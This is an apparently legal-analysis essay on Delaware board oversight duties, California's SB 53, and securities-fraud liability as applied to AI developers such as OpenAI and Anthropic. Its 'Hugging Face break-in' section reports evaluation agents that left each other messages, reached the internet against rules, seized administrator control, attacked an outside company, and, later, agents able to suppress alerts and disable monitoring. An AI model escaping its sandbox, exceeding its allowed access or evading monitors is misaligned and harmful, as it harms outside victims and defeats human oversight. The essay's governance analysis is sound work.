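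Glasscock relied heavily on the fact that SolarWinds had not broken any law. The shareholders pointed to cybersecurity guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, and to a guide from the New York Stock Exchange. But the SEC's guidance covered what companies should disclose, not how they should protect their systems, and the exchange's guide wasn't binding.

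He gave two main reasons for treating a business risk differently from a legal duty. One is close to Bainbridge's objection to second-guessing. Every company could spend more on preventing attacks, and directors ordinarily decide how much to spend, but they may not decide whether the company obeys the law. In Delaware, a director who intends the company to break the law acts in bad faith, even if breaking it would be profitable. A violation that the board knew about is therefore evidence of disloyalty, while a risk that turned out badly usually suggests carelessness at most, and the standard exculpation clause protects directors from paying damages for carelessness.

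The other reason, which is weaker than the first, is causation. Shareholders have to connect the loss to something the board did or failed to do. When a company breaks the law, someone inside it has acted or failed to act, but SolarWinds was the victim of somebody else's crime. Still, a software company controls its passwords as much as an ice cream maker controls whether its ceiling drips. If better oversight would have fixed the password, the board's inaction is still relevant even though the hackers were guilty.

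Glasscock did not rule out liability for business risk altogether. No Delaware court had imposed it on that basis alone, but he could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors handled such a risk in bad faith. He didn't need to decide the question, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his ruling in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), a short order that adopted his reasons without adding any.

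Stuhlmiller and Mammarella (2022), in *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw*, list things that have failed to support an oversight claim: violating an industry standard, disregarding warnings from government agencies, being under investigation, and even settling a case without admitting fault. One possible reason, they suggest, is that legal duties are conspicuous, so a judge can more easily infer that a board that ignored one did so knowingly. A developer's own safety framework looks more like an industry standard than a statute, unless a law requires the developer to follow it.

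The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to a suit over the hotel group Marriott's purchase of a chain whose guest database hackers had already entered. According to Troutman Pepper (2021), a shareholder accused Marriott's directors of failing to check cybersecurity before the purchase and of waiting two months to disclose the breach. The court accepted that cybersecurity was becoming more important to corporate governance, but dismissed the suit because the shareholder hadn't alleged that the board knowingly let Marriott break the law.

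### Suits that get through

The suits that survive mostly involve a law or an official order that the company allegedly broke. Two of the most important since Boeing concerned prescription opioids. Shareholders of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen alleged that its leaders ignored signs that the company was failing to stop suspicious orders. The Court of Chancery dismissed their claim in 2022, after a federal judge in West Virginia found that the company had broken no law. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it in December 2023, holding that the lower court should not have treated the federal judge's findings as settled fact so early in the case. At Walmart, shareholders alleged that directors and officers knew its pharmacies were not complying with the company's agreement with the Drug Enforcement Administration. Part of that suit survived in 2023, and the parties settled for $123 million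 the following year.

Once a suit survives a motion to dismiss, shareholders can use ordinary discovery to demand emails and question directors under oath. They see far more than they could before suing, but a court order usually keeps the material from the public until someone uses it in a public filing or at trial, and oversight suits hardly ever reach trial.

The first to do so was the Facebook privacy case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Shareholders sued in 2018, after it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook was already under a 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order about its privacy practices, so the claim was about more than business risk. The company later paid the FTC $5 billion. The shareholders alleged that the directors had failed to stop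 repeated privacy violations and had agreed to overpay the FTC to protect Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, from personal liability.

The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and was scheduled for eight days, but the parties settled on the second, before Zuckerberg testified. They kept the amount secret until November, when a court filing showed it was $190 million (Insurance Journal, 2025). The shareholders had once sought $8 billion, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*, so the settlement was a little over 2% of that. The money went to Meta (Claims Journal, *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million*, 2025). The board also agreed to new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection.

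A court approved Meta's $190 million settlement in April 2026, with insurers paying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). By then the case was about eight years old. If a suit over an AI model's safety claims took that long, the developer would have replaced the model long before the suit ended.

Insurance helps explain why these cases settle. A Delaware company generally can't reimburse its directors for what they pay to settle a derivative suit, so directors depend on liability insurance. The policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but only after a final judgment establishes it. To win at trial, shareholders would have to prove bad faith, which might eliminate the insurance that could pay them and leave directors owing the money themselves. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to settle before a judge decides what happened,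 even though that decision is the part of a suit that would verify the most. Aneiros and Woody (2023) expect the growing number of oversight claims to put more pressure on this insurance.

### How often claims survive

Before *Marchand*, oversight claims almost never survived a motion to dismiss in Delaware. Legal Dive says "virtually no cases" did. Skadden's *Delaware Courts Examine Caremark After Marchand and Clovis* (2020) goes slightly too far in describing those two cases as the first to survive in more than two decades. In 2012, for example, the Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue the directors of the drug maker Allergan, although the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling on other grounds.

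Stuhlmiller and Mammarella counted 21 published Court of Chancery rulings, issued between *Marchand* and November 2022, on motions to dismiss oversight claims.

| Period | Rulings | Claims that survived | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to August 2020 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| After August 2020, to November 2022 | 12 | 1 (Boeing) | 8% |
| Whole period | 21 | 5 | 24% |

Both lawyers work for Richards, Layton & Finger, which represented directors in the NiSource and SolarWinds cases, but they name all five surviving claims, so readers can check the count. All five involved some regulatory infraction. The apparent sharp drop in the success rate may get more attention than it deserves, because the rates would have been almost the same if two of the early surviving claims had failed and two of the later claims had succeeded.

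Stuhlmiller and Mammarella suggest that boards may have improved their procedures after *Marchand*, leaving shareholders with fewer good cases. It is equally possible that lawyers, encouraged by the early wins, started filing weaker cases. Glasscock complained in the SolarWinds ruling that oversight claims had "bloomed like dandelions after a warm spring rain". A count of rulings can't show which explanation is right. It also leaves out shareholders who inspected the records and decided not to sue.

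Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began and concluded that courts rarely hold directors liable under it, even though it has changed how boards behave. Boeing's August 2026 win in the suit over the door-plug blowout fits that conclusion.

### New limits in Delaware and Texas

Delaware made the first step of a suit, the shareholder's request for company records, harder in March 2025, when its governor signed Senate Bill 21. Courts could previously order a company to hand over emails if its formal records didn't answer the shareholder's questions. The new law replaced this fairly open standard with a fixed list that includes the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to the board, recent financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The request must describe the records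 "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to the shareholder's purpose.

The list covers much of what directors saw but very little of what managers knew. A Blue Bell shareholder could still get the minutes that never mentioned listeria, which were central to that case, but not the laboratory results that stopped with management. For a safety claim, the list would also exclude test logs, or a researcher's memo objecting to a risk report, unless somebody had sent them to the board.

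Even board papers might be open to dispute, because the law covers materials that directors received "in connection with actions taken by the board". A company could argue that this excludes a slide deck if the directors listened to the presentation and then did nothing. That would be a serious gap in an oversight case, where the complaint is usually that directors failed to act. A judge might well read the phrase more broadly.

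The Delaware General Assembly allowed the court to order a company that has no minutes to produce the nearest equivalent. This may not help much, because it doesn't cover companies that keep very brief minutes. To get any other record, a shareholder must show a compelling need for it and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary, which is hard to do if the shareholder has never seen it.

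Supporters of the law make a reasonable case. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) presents the law as a limit on "vexatious" demands. Searching executives' email is expensive, the company's shareholders ultimately bear the cost, and a single shareholder can impose it without showing that anyone did wrong. The list also keeps the minutes and board papers that judges have relied on most. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, connects the law with Delaware's efforts to reassure companies that might otherwise leave. If strict rules drove companies to Texas, their shareholders could end up with weaker rights than Senate Bill 21 gives them.

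The main argument against Senate Bill 21 follows from Shapira's point that access to records made the recent successes possible. Ryan Philp, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told Legal Dive much the same. The bill does not change discovery, but a shareholder gets discovery only after surviving dismissal, and must now survive it with fewer documents. Some evidence also contradicts the common complaint that lawyers bring these suits mainly for excessive fees. *Attorneys' Fee Awards in Delaware*, by Prestipino and Klausner, examines ten years of awards in derivative suits and class actions, and finds that the typical award was reasonable and the notorious ones were extreme outliers. Reasonable fees don't prove that the suits were worthwhile.

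*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) recounts that some academics also argued that the law unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's powers. In the test case, a shareholder of Clearway Energy alleged that the company had overpaid its majority owner for a wind project. He challenged the part of Senate Bill 21 that protects deals with controlling shareholders if independent directors or the other shareholders approve them. The case did not concern records. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld those protections, including their application to past deals, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). Justice Gary Traynor reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims, and that the legislature had the power to change the rules for deciding them.

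Headlines reporting that the court upheld Senate Bill 21 are a little misleading, because the Delaware Supreme Court has not ruled on the bill's limits on records. Traynor noted that the questions before the court did not involve those limits. They are in force, and his deference to the legislature suggests that a challenge would be difficult.

Texas's 2025 law restricting who can sue, which let Southwest Airlines block a holder of 100 shares, has a similar justification. Someone with a tiny stake loses almost nothing if a bad suit costs the company millions, and may be acting mainly for a lawyer. A holder of 3% would bear more of the loss, and so has more reason to sue only when the claim is good.

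Hardly anyone owns 3% of a very large company. Those who do are mostly founders, early backers and big fund managers, and they often have reasons not to sue the board. The pension funds that bring many oversight suits would usually own less than that. The threshold also applies however strong the evidence is. A SpaceX shareholder who obtained a memo proving that the directors knew a safety claim was false would still need 3% of the company's stock to bring a derivative suit over it.

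## Applying the oversight duty to an AI developer's board

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by the middle of 2026. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) noted this in May in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, and Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported that it was still true in June. The closest suits since then concern training data, and shareholders filed both in federal courts in California. In August, a shareholder accused Apple's leaders of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop the company's AI services (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). Another sued Alphabet's leaders on 11 November (Bot Mutiny, *Rosen v. Pichai*, 2026). The Alphabet complaint alleges that the board ignored red flags about unlawful training on creative works, images and voiceprints (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring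 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). It also connects $169.6 billion of share buybacks with risks that investors allegedly never saw (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*).

Both plaintiffs relied on laws that already bind the company, such as copyright law, which is a sensible approach given the history of oversight suits. Neither suit is about whether a model is dangerous.

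Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI does not change the legal standard. Shareholders still have to prove bad faith, and judges will assess how directors supervised the technology, not the technology itself. He mostly discusses companies that use AI to monitor themselves, but his argument seems to apply equally well to companies that build it. A judge would probably readily call severe model risks mission critical at a company like Anthropic, which presents its corporate form to investors as part of its commitment to AI safety, but would find it harder to decide whether the directors let the company break a law.

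### The law a board now has to oversee

Until recently, safety frameworks were voluntary. The SolarWinds ruling would have been an obstacle for a shareholder who complained that directors had ignored one, because the court relied largely on the fact that the security guidance in that case wasn't binding. California changed this in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the fullest obligations apply to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million the year before. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. A developer that doesn't follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million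 per violation.

Under SB 53, a director who knows that the company is breaking a promise in its published framework also knows that it is breaking the law. The trial rules in *Clovis* gained legal force in much the same way, once the company wrote them into its protocol with the FDA.

The company still decides how strict its safety framework is. SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must address, including risk thresholds, outside assessments and the risk that a model used internally might evade human oversight, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A board that expected the company to breach its framework could therefore approve a weaker one first.

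California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Outsiders will learn little from these documents, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the public will get an annual report containing only anonymised, aggregated information.

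For directors, the most important part of SB 53 may be its rule on employee complaints. A large developer must let staff who work on critical safety risks report anonymously if they believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. At Blue Bell and Boeing, managers didn't pass the most alarming information on to the board. Directors who receive the reports SB 53 requires can't easily claim later that nobody told them.

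Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, but that wouldn't block an oversight suit. Blue Bell's shareholders couldn't enforce food-safety law either. They sued the directors for breaching their own duty of oversight, and used regulators' findings as part of their evidence.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and define the term exactly as California does (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The EU AI Act's formal requirements go further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Delaware judge would probably treat a knowing breach of European law as a breach of positive law, though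 the leading product-safety cases all involved American regulators.

These statutes don't cover everything developers promise. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, but its older Preparedness Framework remains in effect. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) called the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. The Preparedness Framework, for example, commits OpenAI to halting further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities in certain fields, and to working with outside evaluators. The newer framework lacks the first commitment and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The older one also applies to models OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly concerns models it releases. If this reading is right, OpenAI made its strictest promises in the document that is less clearly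 enforceable.

A shareholder could still argue that SB 53 covers both documents. The statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. In February 2026 a watchdog already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied, according to the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

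SB 53 also gives way to any federal law that preempts it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from acting alone. If the federal government blocked state laws without passing a substitute, American developers' frameworks would become voluntary again, at least in the United States.

### The Hugging Face break-in

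The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is the best available test of what counts as a red flag at an AI company. OpenAI was measuring how well several released and unreleased models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, taking long sequences of actions on their own inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere.

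The agents left notes for each other in an internal system that stored software packages, and also used it to reach the internet. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get material related to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the detail about the June alert from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

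| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Posted the first note and reached the internet | By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 to 27 June | Took administrator control of the package system | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the agents and let the evaluation continue |
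| 4 to 8 July | Overloaded the system, then set up a new message board after the repair | Staff opened a security incident, rebuilt the system and resumed the evaluations |
| 10 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its servers | Nobody connected the attack with OpenAI's tests |
| 16 July | Continued working inside OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face announced the breach publicly |
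| 19 to 21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led to an investigation; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day |

When the company found out therefore depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. One team had seen the essential behaviour almost two months before the disclosure, but OpenAI says its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage. An oversight claim depends on when the directors heard, and nothing OpenAI has published shows that they knew before 21 July. In September, Not For Private Gain did not know whether anyone had told the company's safety committee about the earlier failures. Without evidence that someone had, a claim that the board ignored a red flag before July would probably fail, however obvious the warnings were to the staff who saw them.

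A claim that the board had no adequate reporting system would be easier to plead but might still fail. OpenAI admits that weak escalation contributed to the incident. It also had a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These are serious failures of management. But directors only have to try in good faith to have a reporting system, and OpenAI had a committee with real authority over safety. *NiSource* suggests that a judge would find that OpenAI had a system but it worked badly, which isn't enough for liability.

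After 21 July the directors' position changed because the incident was public knowledge. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". If its agents escaped again in a similar way, the directors could hardly argue, as NiSource's directors did, that earlier problems were too remote from the eventual accident to put them on notice.

OpenAI's response would help the directors. The company quarantined the main model involved, paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put stricter monitoring on its riskier research. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review (Fortune, 2026). By the end of August, the company had restarted its largest training run. If another incident followed, a shareholder would want the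 minutes showing whether the directors had considered the restart and what evidence they had seen.

OpenAI may already have given its directors a further warning. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state notes in its complaint that OpenAI reported in early October that it had found internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Matera argues that evidence of a failing monitoring system is itself a kind of red flag, since directors who depend on the system need to know when to stop trusting it. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July was also such evidence, because an outsider had noticed the attack before OpenAI's own tools flagged it.

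Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, after someone accidentally left them in environments without a sandbox. OpenAI's experience alone might be only a general warning to those companies' directors, like the cybersecurity briefing at SolarWinds, but an incident involving their own model is a much more specific warning.

### Whether OpenAI broke any reporting law

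OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena review California's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

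Arnold and Llerena doubt that the July incident meets all of these conditions. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, so it arguably wasn't designed to elicit an attack on an outside company. But it was unclear in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the limited damage made an increase in catastrophic risk even harder to show. They think the definition gets the order backwards, because regulators often need a report to find out whether an incident was deceptive or dangerous. The agents that could disable monitoring seem to fit the statutory wording better, though someone would still have to show the increase in risk.

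The Next Web, citing Politico, also reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. That change would help future plaintiffs, since a board that ignored a similar escape would then be ignoring a legal obligation.

California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Fifteen states demanded more transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued in November. These actions don't prove a violation, and in the past, being under investigation has not been enough to support an oversight claim.

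A Delaware judge might therefore treat the July incident as a business risk, as in the SolarWinds case. That case's argument about causation wouldn't apply, because OpenAI's own models carried out the attack, but the directors' freedom to decide how much to spend on prevention would still protect them unless they knew of a legal violation.

### Who sits on the boards

Anthropic's public shareholders have very little say over its directors. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The seven co-founders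 control that share together, and they include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair.

The trust could improve oversight while making it harder for shareholders to sue. Directors chosen by disinterested trustees have less reason to overlook a danger for the sake of revenue, and the trustees can remove a negligent director without proving bad faith. But a shareholder who wants to sue without first asking the board must disqualify at least half the directors. Because the trust chooses a majority of the board, that half must include at least one director the trust chose. Showing that some directors are too close to the founders therefore won't be enough, and the shareholder will usually have to show that the directors the trust chose face liability themselves.

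The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. All of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 concessions. These let the committee require the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release.

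In the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He reported no pushback. This testimony is better evidence of oversight than a committee charter because it shows directors changing what the company did, but nobody has published when the delays happened or what prompted them.

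The advocacy group Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has enough help. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone specifically to support their oversight. OpenAI had also agreed to appoint a second director to sit only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, and by September it hadn't named one. It had added two people to both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. The group has a long-standing quarrel with OpenAI, but these are mostly checkable facts about who holds which position.

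The committee belongs to the foundation, so a shareholder of the for-profit company probably couldn't use a derivative suit to challenge Kolter's work on it. The attorneys general are better placed to do that. Shareholders could still sue the directors who sit on both boards. When those directors meet as directors of the company, they would find it hard to ignore anything they had learned at the foundation.

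### How Delaware treats public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to weigh more than profit, but Delaware's statute heavily protects directors when they do this balancing, which limits how far the duty can be used to enforce safety promises. A decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A director with no conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong hasn't acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of exculpation, unless the charter provides otherwise. In practice, this rules out damages in most cases. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of those people's interest in the company's public benefit.

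Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private PBC, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the stock. In a listed one, they must own either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, on the day they sue. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Few ordinary investors have that much in one company, but a pension fund could easily meet the threshold. It is far lower than 2% of Anthropic's stock, since 2% of just the shares sold in its $81.3 billion offering was worth about $1.6 billion.

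OpenAI is private, so the full 2% ownership threshold applies. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake, which was 26% at the restructuring, at close to $200 billion. That implies a 2% stake is worth roughly $15 billion, and the few investors who hold that much are seldom hostile to management. If OpenAI goes public, the threshold will fall to $2 million.

These limits apply to suits about balancing. An oversight claim instead alleges that directors knowingly failed to monitor the company at all, and Delaware sets no special ownership threshold for it. A holder of one Anthropic share could in principle bring one. Directors might respond that a complaint about neglected safety is really about balancing, especially if the company had broken no law. Pleading a statutory breach would help the shareholder here too, since a company isn't free to balance its legal obligations against profit.

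Delaware also requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock when the alleged wrong happened. People who first bought Anthropic shares in the November offering therefore can't bring a derivative suit over anything its board did before then.

OpenAI's charter may give its shareholders a slightly better argument than the statute does. Under its mission-only rule for safety and security, directors couldn't justify ignoring a warning by pointing to the cost of a delay. A director who knowingly ignored a warning for that reason would be violating the charter, which is hard to reconcile with good faith. But the strength of this argument could depend heavily on which decisions OpenAI counts as "safety and security", and it hasn't publicly explained that.

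### A complaint argued with and without a statute

Suppose a listed Delaware developer, large enough for SB 53 to apply in full, promises that an outside firm will test the isolation of its sandboxes before any highly capable model runs in them. In February it skips the test to save three weeks. A safety engineer reports this through the anonymous channel. All nine directors receive the report in April, with a note from management that the test is "in progress". The minutes record that the board noted the item. In June the model escapes and breaks into a payments company's systems. The developer pays $400 million in compensation, loses several government contracts and admits that it never hired the outside firm. A shareholder who has owned 50 shares for two years requests the board's papers and obtains the report, the note and the minutes.

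In one version of the case, the developer made the promise in the framework it published under SB 53. The claim that the board had no reporting system is weak, because the bad news did reach the directors. It would be much stronger if the company had never set up the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires.

The red-flag claim is far better. The engineer told the directors about a specific breach of the law, and the missing test concerned the safeguard that failed. That deals with the objection that defeated the NiSource claim. The directors would answer that they were entitled to rely on management, but they had a written warning from someone who knew the facts, and they apparently never asked whether the test had taken place. Since all nine directors received the report, the shareholder could reasonably argue that at least five face a substantial likelihood of liability, which is enough to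 sue without asking the board first.

The suit would have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. After the August 2026 ruling for Boeing's directors, Skadden stressed that bad faith remains difficult to plead even when shareholders have the company's records. But Boeing's board had overhauled its safety oversight after the 737 MAX crashes (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*, 2026), and the hypothetical board did nothing comparable. The shareholder would also have trouble showing causation. If the outside firm would have missed the flaw, the company would have suffered the same loss even with a diligent board.

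In the other version, the promise appears only in a separate voluntary policy, and the other facts are the same. The engineer can still use the anonymous channel, because it covers serious public dangers as well as legal violations, and the directors again ignore the report. This time, they have been told of a breach of the company's own policy. A judge who followed the SolarWinds ruling would probably treat the skipped test as a decision about how much to spend on managing a risk. At worst that would be carelessness, which the usual charter clause covers. If the directors had also approved a public statement that the company followed the policy, they might face a claim about the false statement instead.

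The shareholder's best argument would be that the voluntary policy is itself a framework under SB 53. If that failed, the shareholder could argue that the directors received a written warning about a danger to the public and made no inquiry, and that this is the extreme case of business risk for which Glasscock left open the possibility of liability in the SolarWinds ruling. No Delaware court has yet imposed liability on that basis, so the suit would probably fail.

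It seems odd that the same conduct, harm and warning could lead to opposite results depending on which document contains the promise. The rule also gives developers a reason to keep the framework they publish under SB 53 minimal and put stricter commitments elsewhere. Still, even a failed suit could make a safety claim more verifiable, because the judge's opinion would probably describe the engineer's report and what the directors did with it.

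### Whose losses count

The main objection to relying on the oversight duty is that it protects the developer rather than third parties. In the hypothetical case, the shareholder's suit covers only the developer's losses. The payments company and any customers who lost money would have to sue the developer themselves. If a model harmed millions of people without costing the developer money, there might be no damages to recover under this duty.

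Defenders of the duty can reply that a developer usually suffers when its models hurt other people. It may have to pay fines and compensation, and customers may stop trusting it. OpenAI says its response to the July incident came at significant cost and delayed its research, and California wants a court to take away profits from what it calls risky practices. Boeing paid heavily for the 737 MAX disaster. Directors who care only about the company's interests therefore still have reasons to prevent harm to others.

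The fines under SB 53 are small, at no more than $1 million per violation for a company with over $500 million in revenue. They may matter more than their size suggests, because a board that knowingly accepted them as a cost of doing business would be acting in bad faith. This reasoning is close to Pollman's view of the duty's public purpose, and it is probably the best argument for using a rule that protects the company to protect the public.

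The reply works well for accidents that a company survives and has to pay for, but it is much weaker for the worst dangers. SB 53 addresses events that could kill dozens of people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and a catastrophic failure could cost far more than the developer is worth. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the public would bear the rest. Directors who protect the company well could therefore rationally spend too little on preventing such an event, and as long as they broke no law and watched the risk in good faith, the oversight duty would give nobody a remedy.

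## When a safety claim is legally false

Investors who lose money because of a false safety claim can sue over the claim itself and keep whatever they recover. In autumn 2022, soon after the Delaware court dismissed the SolarWinds oversight suit, the company agreed to pay $26 million to settle a class action by investors who had bought its shares and accused it of misdescribing its security. Those investors didn't have to show that any director had acted in bad faith.

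### Fraud and share offerings

Most suits of this kind rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942 to forbid fraud in the buying and selling of securities. A private investor has to prove six things.

| Element | What the investor must show | How it applies to a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Material misstatement | The statement was false or misleading about something a reasonable investor would consider important | Easier for a claim about a product's security than for one about a remote catastrophe |
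| Scienter | The speaker knew this or was reckless about it | The evidence is usually inside the company |
| Connection with a trade | The statement was of a kind that investors would rely on | A public risk report would probably qualify |
| Reliance | The investor depended on the statement | Courts presume this for widely traded stock, but not for a private company's |
| Economic loss | The investor lost money | People harmed by a model who own no stock can't sue |
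| Loss causation | The falsehood caused the loss, usually because the price fell when the truth came out | A danger that stays hidden causes no such fall |

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. This helps anyone suing over a catastrophic risk, because a developer could not dismiss the risk as unimportant just because it was unlikely. For example, a 1% chance of an accident that would wipe out a $500 billion company is an expected loss of $5 billion, which most investors would want to know about. Judges don't apply the test this mechanically, however.

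Scienter is usually the hardest element. Since 1995, investors have had to plead facts that create a "strong inference" of it, and the Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors normally can't use discovery until they have met this standard, so they depend on former employees, leaks and government investigations for evidence. The SEC's task is easier because it has subpoena power and doesn't need to prove reliance or loss.

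Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter, but it covers only a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. If the document contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out a material fact it needed to include, buyers can sue without proving intent. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, although it can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the price to fall. Directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. This liability gives directors a personal reason to ask how the company knows that a safety claim is true.

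Section 11 damages can be very large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which implies about 980 million shares. If the shares later fell below the offer price, damages could approach $1 billion for each dollar of the fall that a court attributed to a false statement. But investors must show that they bought shares issued under that particular registration statement, which gets harder once older shares are also on the market. They must also sue within three years of the offering, so they could not use Section 11 against a falsehood that surfaced after that. SpaceX's arbitration provisions and ban on class actions would probably force its investors to bring such claims individually.

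### Vague praise, opinions and predictions

Companies often argue in their defense that a statement was too vague for anyone to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer after regulators barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures. Cigna had said it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules, and its code of ethics stressed integrity. A federal appeals court in New York found these statements too generic to mislead a reasonable investor and described the suit as an attempt to recast mismanagement as fraud.

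But in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), the same court had let investors sue over more specific statements. JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, told investors about its pollution-control equipment and its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, but not that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution. The court reasoned that the description suggested the measures were working. A developer that describes round-the-clock monitoring of its models takes a similar risk if it knows that agents have been getting past the monitors.

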